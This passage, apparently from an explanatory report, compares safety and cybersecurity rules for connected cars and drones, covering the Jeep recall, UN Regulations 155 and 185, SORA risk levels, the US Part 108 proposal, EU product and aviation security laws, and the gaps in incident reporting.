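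The recall paperwork is poorly suited to a security vulnerability. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, and FCA US estimated that 1 per cent of them had the defect. That percentage would make sense for a batch of weak bolts, but it is hard to interpret for a software flaw in a widely used radio. FCA US also stated in the recall report that it had not determined that a defect existed, but in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, it stated that it had decided that one did. US rules prescribe that wording for recall letters, which probably explains the contradiction.

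Still, the recall worked for distributing a security fix. By July 2017, FCA US had remedied 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6 per cent, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The case shows that NHTSA was willing to ask for a recall before anyone was hurt. It did not settle whether every dangerous vulnerability is legally a defect, because FCA US acted voluntarily and no court had to decide.

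### Rules for driverless cars

Regulation 155 covers attacks on any modern car, and a further UN regulation will cover the general behaviour of automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the new regulation on 24 June 2026.

The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet binding. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

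The regulation on automated driving systems relies less on pass-or-fail tests than many vehicle rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it depends mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the car is in service. This is a sensible response to the difficulty of testing for rare failures, but a safety case can rest on assumptions that an attacker can break, such as the assumption that two sensors will not fail together. Regulation 155 also applies to passenger cars and goods vehicles, so a driverless car will need approval under both regulations in countries that apply both. Someone then has to check that the safety case and the cyber risk assessment make compatible assumptions.

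A parallel global text is meant for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position. China, which suspended new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage, has based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions. The global draft also requires cars to record safety-relevant data about their automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. To tell a fault from an attack, investigators could compare those recordings with the security data that Regulation 155 requires.

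### How SORA assesses a drone flight

Drone regulators often assess the flight as well as the machine, because the same drone is far more dangerous over a city than over a field. Their main method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, included version 2.5 in its official guidance on complying with European drone rules, *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

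The operator first gives the flight a ground risk class, based on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class. The operator then rates the risk of hitting other aircraft. The two ratings give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. According to Autonomy Global's *Securing the Skies*, this level determines how strictly the operator must meet safety objectives such as those for the drone's design, its radio link, crew training and the weather.

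Behind the ground risk classes is a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If $\lambda$ is the rate at which the operator loses control of the drone, and $N$ is the average number of deaths each time, then

$$\lambda N \le 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

A drone that would kill somebody in one out of 100 losses of control may therefore lose control at most once in 10,000 hours, which corresponds roughly to SAIL IV. The operator also has to show that a malfunctioning drone will stay out of neighbouring areas, where more people may live.

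This reasoning assumes that the drone comes down at a roughly random point along its route. If an intruder brings it down on a crowd, $N$ could be 1 instead of 0.01, and the same rate of losing control would be 100 times too high.

The earlier version of SORA largely left security out. The version history in JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) shows that a cyber annex was added to the drafts in 2021, and slides from EASA (2023) indicate that the main text refers to this annex where cyber threats may affect safety. The cyber safety extension adds security requirements to the existing safety objectives, and the SAIL again determines how strict they are. It does not estimate a rate of attack. The UK aviation regulator, the CAA, based its *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) on the extension, and the guidance calls cybersecurity a fundamental part of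 safe drone operations.

Linking security to the SAIL spares operators a second rating scale and directs most of the effort to flights that would be dangerous even without an attack. But it can underrate the danger of an attack on a drone with a harmless route. A crop-survey drone that flies only over fields gets a low SAIL and light security requirements, although an intruder could fly it to the nearest town. A virtual fence may not help, because a spoofer can make the drone appear to be inside it. A separate device that shuts the drone down gives stronger protection if it does not use the same satellite signal or accept commands over the same radio link.

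### US flights beyond visual line of sight

The United States still has no general rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had until 7 December 2026 to issue one, known as Part 108. On 3 December, the final text was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July. The August 2025 proposal includes cybersecurity requirements, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

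The most contentious part of the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. If an aircraft's transmitter fails without the pilot noticing, the pilot may expect a drone to give way even though the drone cannot detect the aircraft.

Attackers could exploit the same arrangement because ADS-B, the usual broadcast system, has no authentication. Somebody on the ground could transmit the position of a nonexistent aircraft and make drones swerve or land. A backup transmitter would help if the main one failed but not against false broadcasts, whereas a camera or radar on the drone could help in both cases. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Ryan adds that a later GAO report found gaps in the agency's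 planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### European rules for products and organizations

Two further European laws deal with security, and each covers drones only in part. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which sets security requirements for products with digital components. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027. It excludes several products that have their own rules, including cars under EU type approval, medical devices and certified aviation equipment. Most small consumer drones need no aviation certificate, so the Act covers them. Design mistakes that can cause accidents but that attackers cannot exploit still fall under safety law.

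EASA's information-security rules, known as Part-IS, apply to organizations rather than products. They took effect in October 2025 for aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports, and in February 2026 for airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services, among others. These organizations must manage any information-security risk that could affect aviation safety. A stolen staff list, for example, is outside the rules' scope unless it could help somebody endanger a flight. The rules also cover providers of digital traffic services for drones, but did not originally cover ordinary drone operators.

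### Reporting accidents and attacks

Safety laws usually require a report after a collision, and security laws after an intrusion or attempted intrusion. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the crash-reporting duties for automated cars in the United States. The table compares them with the main duties elsewhere.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
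|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order, severe crashes | deaths, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or an automated car towed away | five days |
| NHTSA's crash order, lesser crashes | certain crashes of automated cars with property damage | the 15th of the next month |
| FAA's rule for small drones | serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | ten days |
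| UN Regulation 155 | results of security monitoring, including new attacks | at least once a year |
| Cyber Resilience Act | vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | first warning within 24 hours |
| Part-IS | incidents and vulnerabilities that pose a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours |

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car also counts as involved if its behaviour contributed to somebody else's collision. Under this definition, a company needn't know the cause of a crash before reporting it, so a crash caused by an attack is reportable too. Companies must update a report when certain items change, such as the severity of injuries or the position of the airbags, but interference is not a separate item. A company that discovers weeks later that somebody tampered with the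 car would have to add this to the written narrative.

The next table applies the crash order and Regulation 155 to five events, as if one company were subject to both.

| Event | Crash report | Security report |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud fault stops 100 robotaxis in traffic, with no collision | no | no |
| An attack on the cloud service does the same | no | yes, but possibly months later |
| A wrong setting makes a car narrowly miss a pedestrian | no | only if the company suspects tampering |
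| An attack causes a crash that looks like a malfunction | yes | not until the company recognizes the attack |
| Researchers take control of a parked car and publish the method | no | yes, as a vulnerability |

The gaps are wider in practice. A robotaxi company that operates only in the United States does not have to file the yearly UN report, so neither duty would cover an attack that stopped its fleet without a collision. The rules for small drones in Europe are also unclear. If somebody spoofs a drone's satellite signal and the drone lands undamaged, the manufacturer might reasonably doubt whether this is a security incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody has entered the drone's software.

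NHTSA considered requiring reports of near misses but decided against it, partly because they would add to the burden on companies, which it already estimates at 19,208 hours a year. The agency also relies on consumer complaints and press reports, and manufacturers must separately report any safety defect they find. These channels worked for the Jeep, whose weakness became public through a dramatic demonstration. They are less likely to reveal a near miss that no passenger noticed.

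The case for requiring reports of mass stoppages is stronger, because they are rare, obvious and easy to count. A duty to report whenever, say, 20 vehicles stop in traffic within ten minutes would add very little paperwork. It would also apply before anyone knew whether the cause was a broken server or an intruder.
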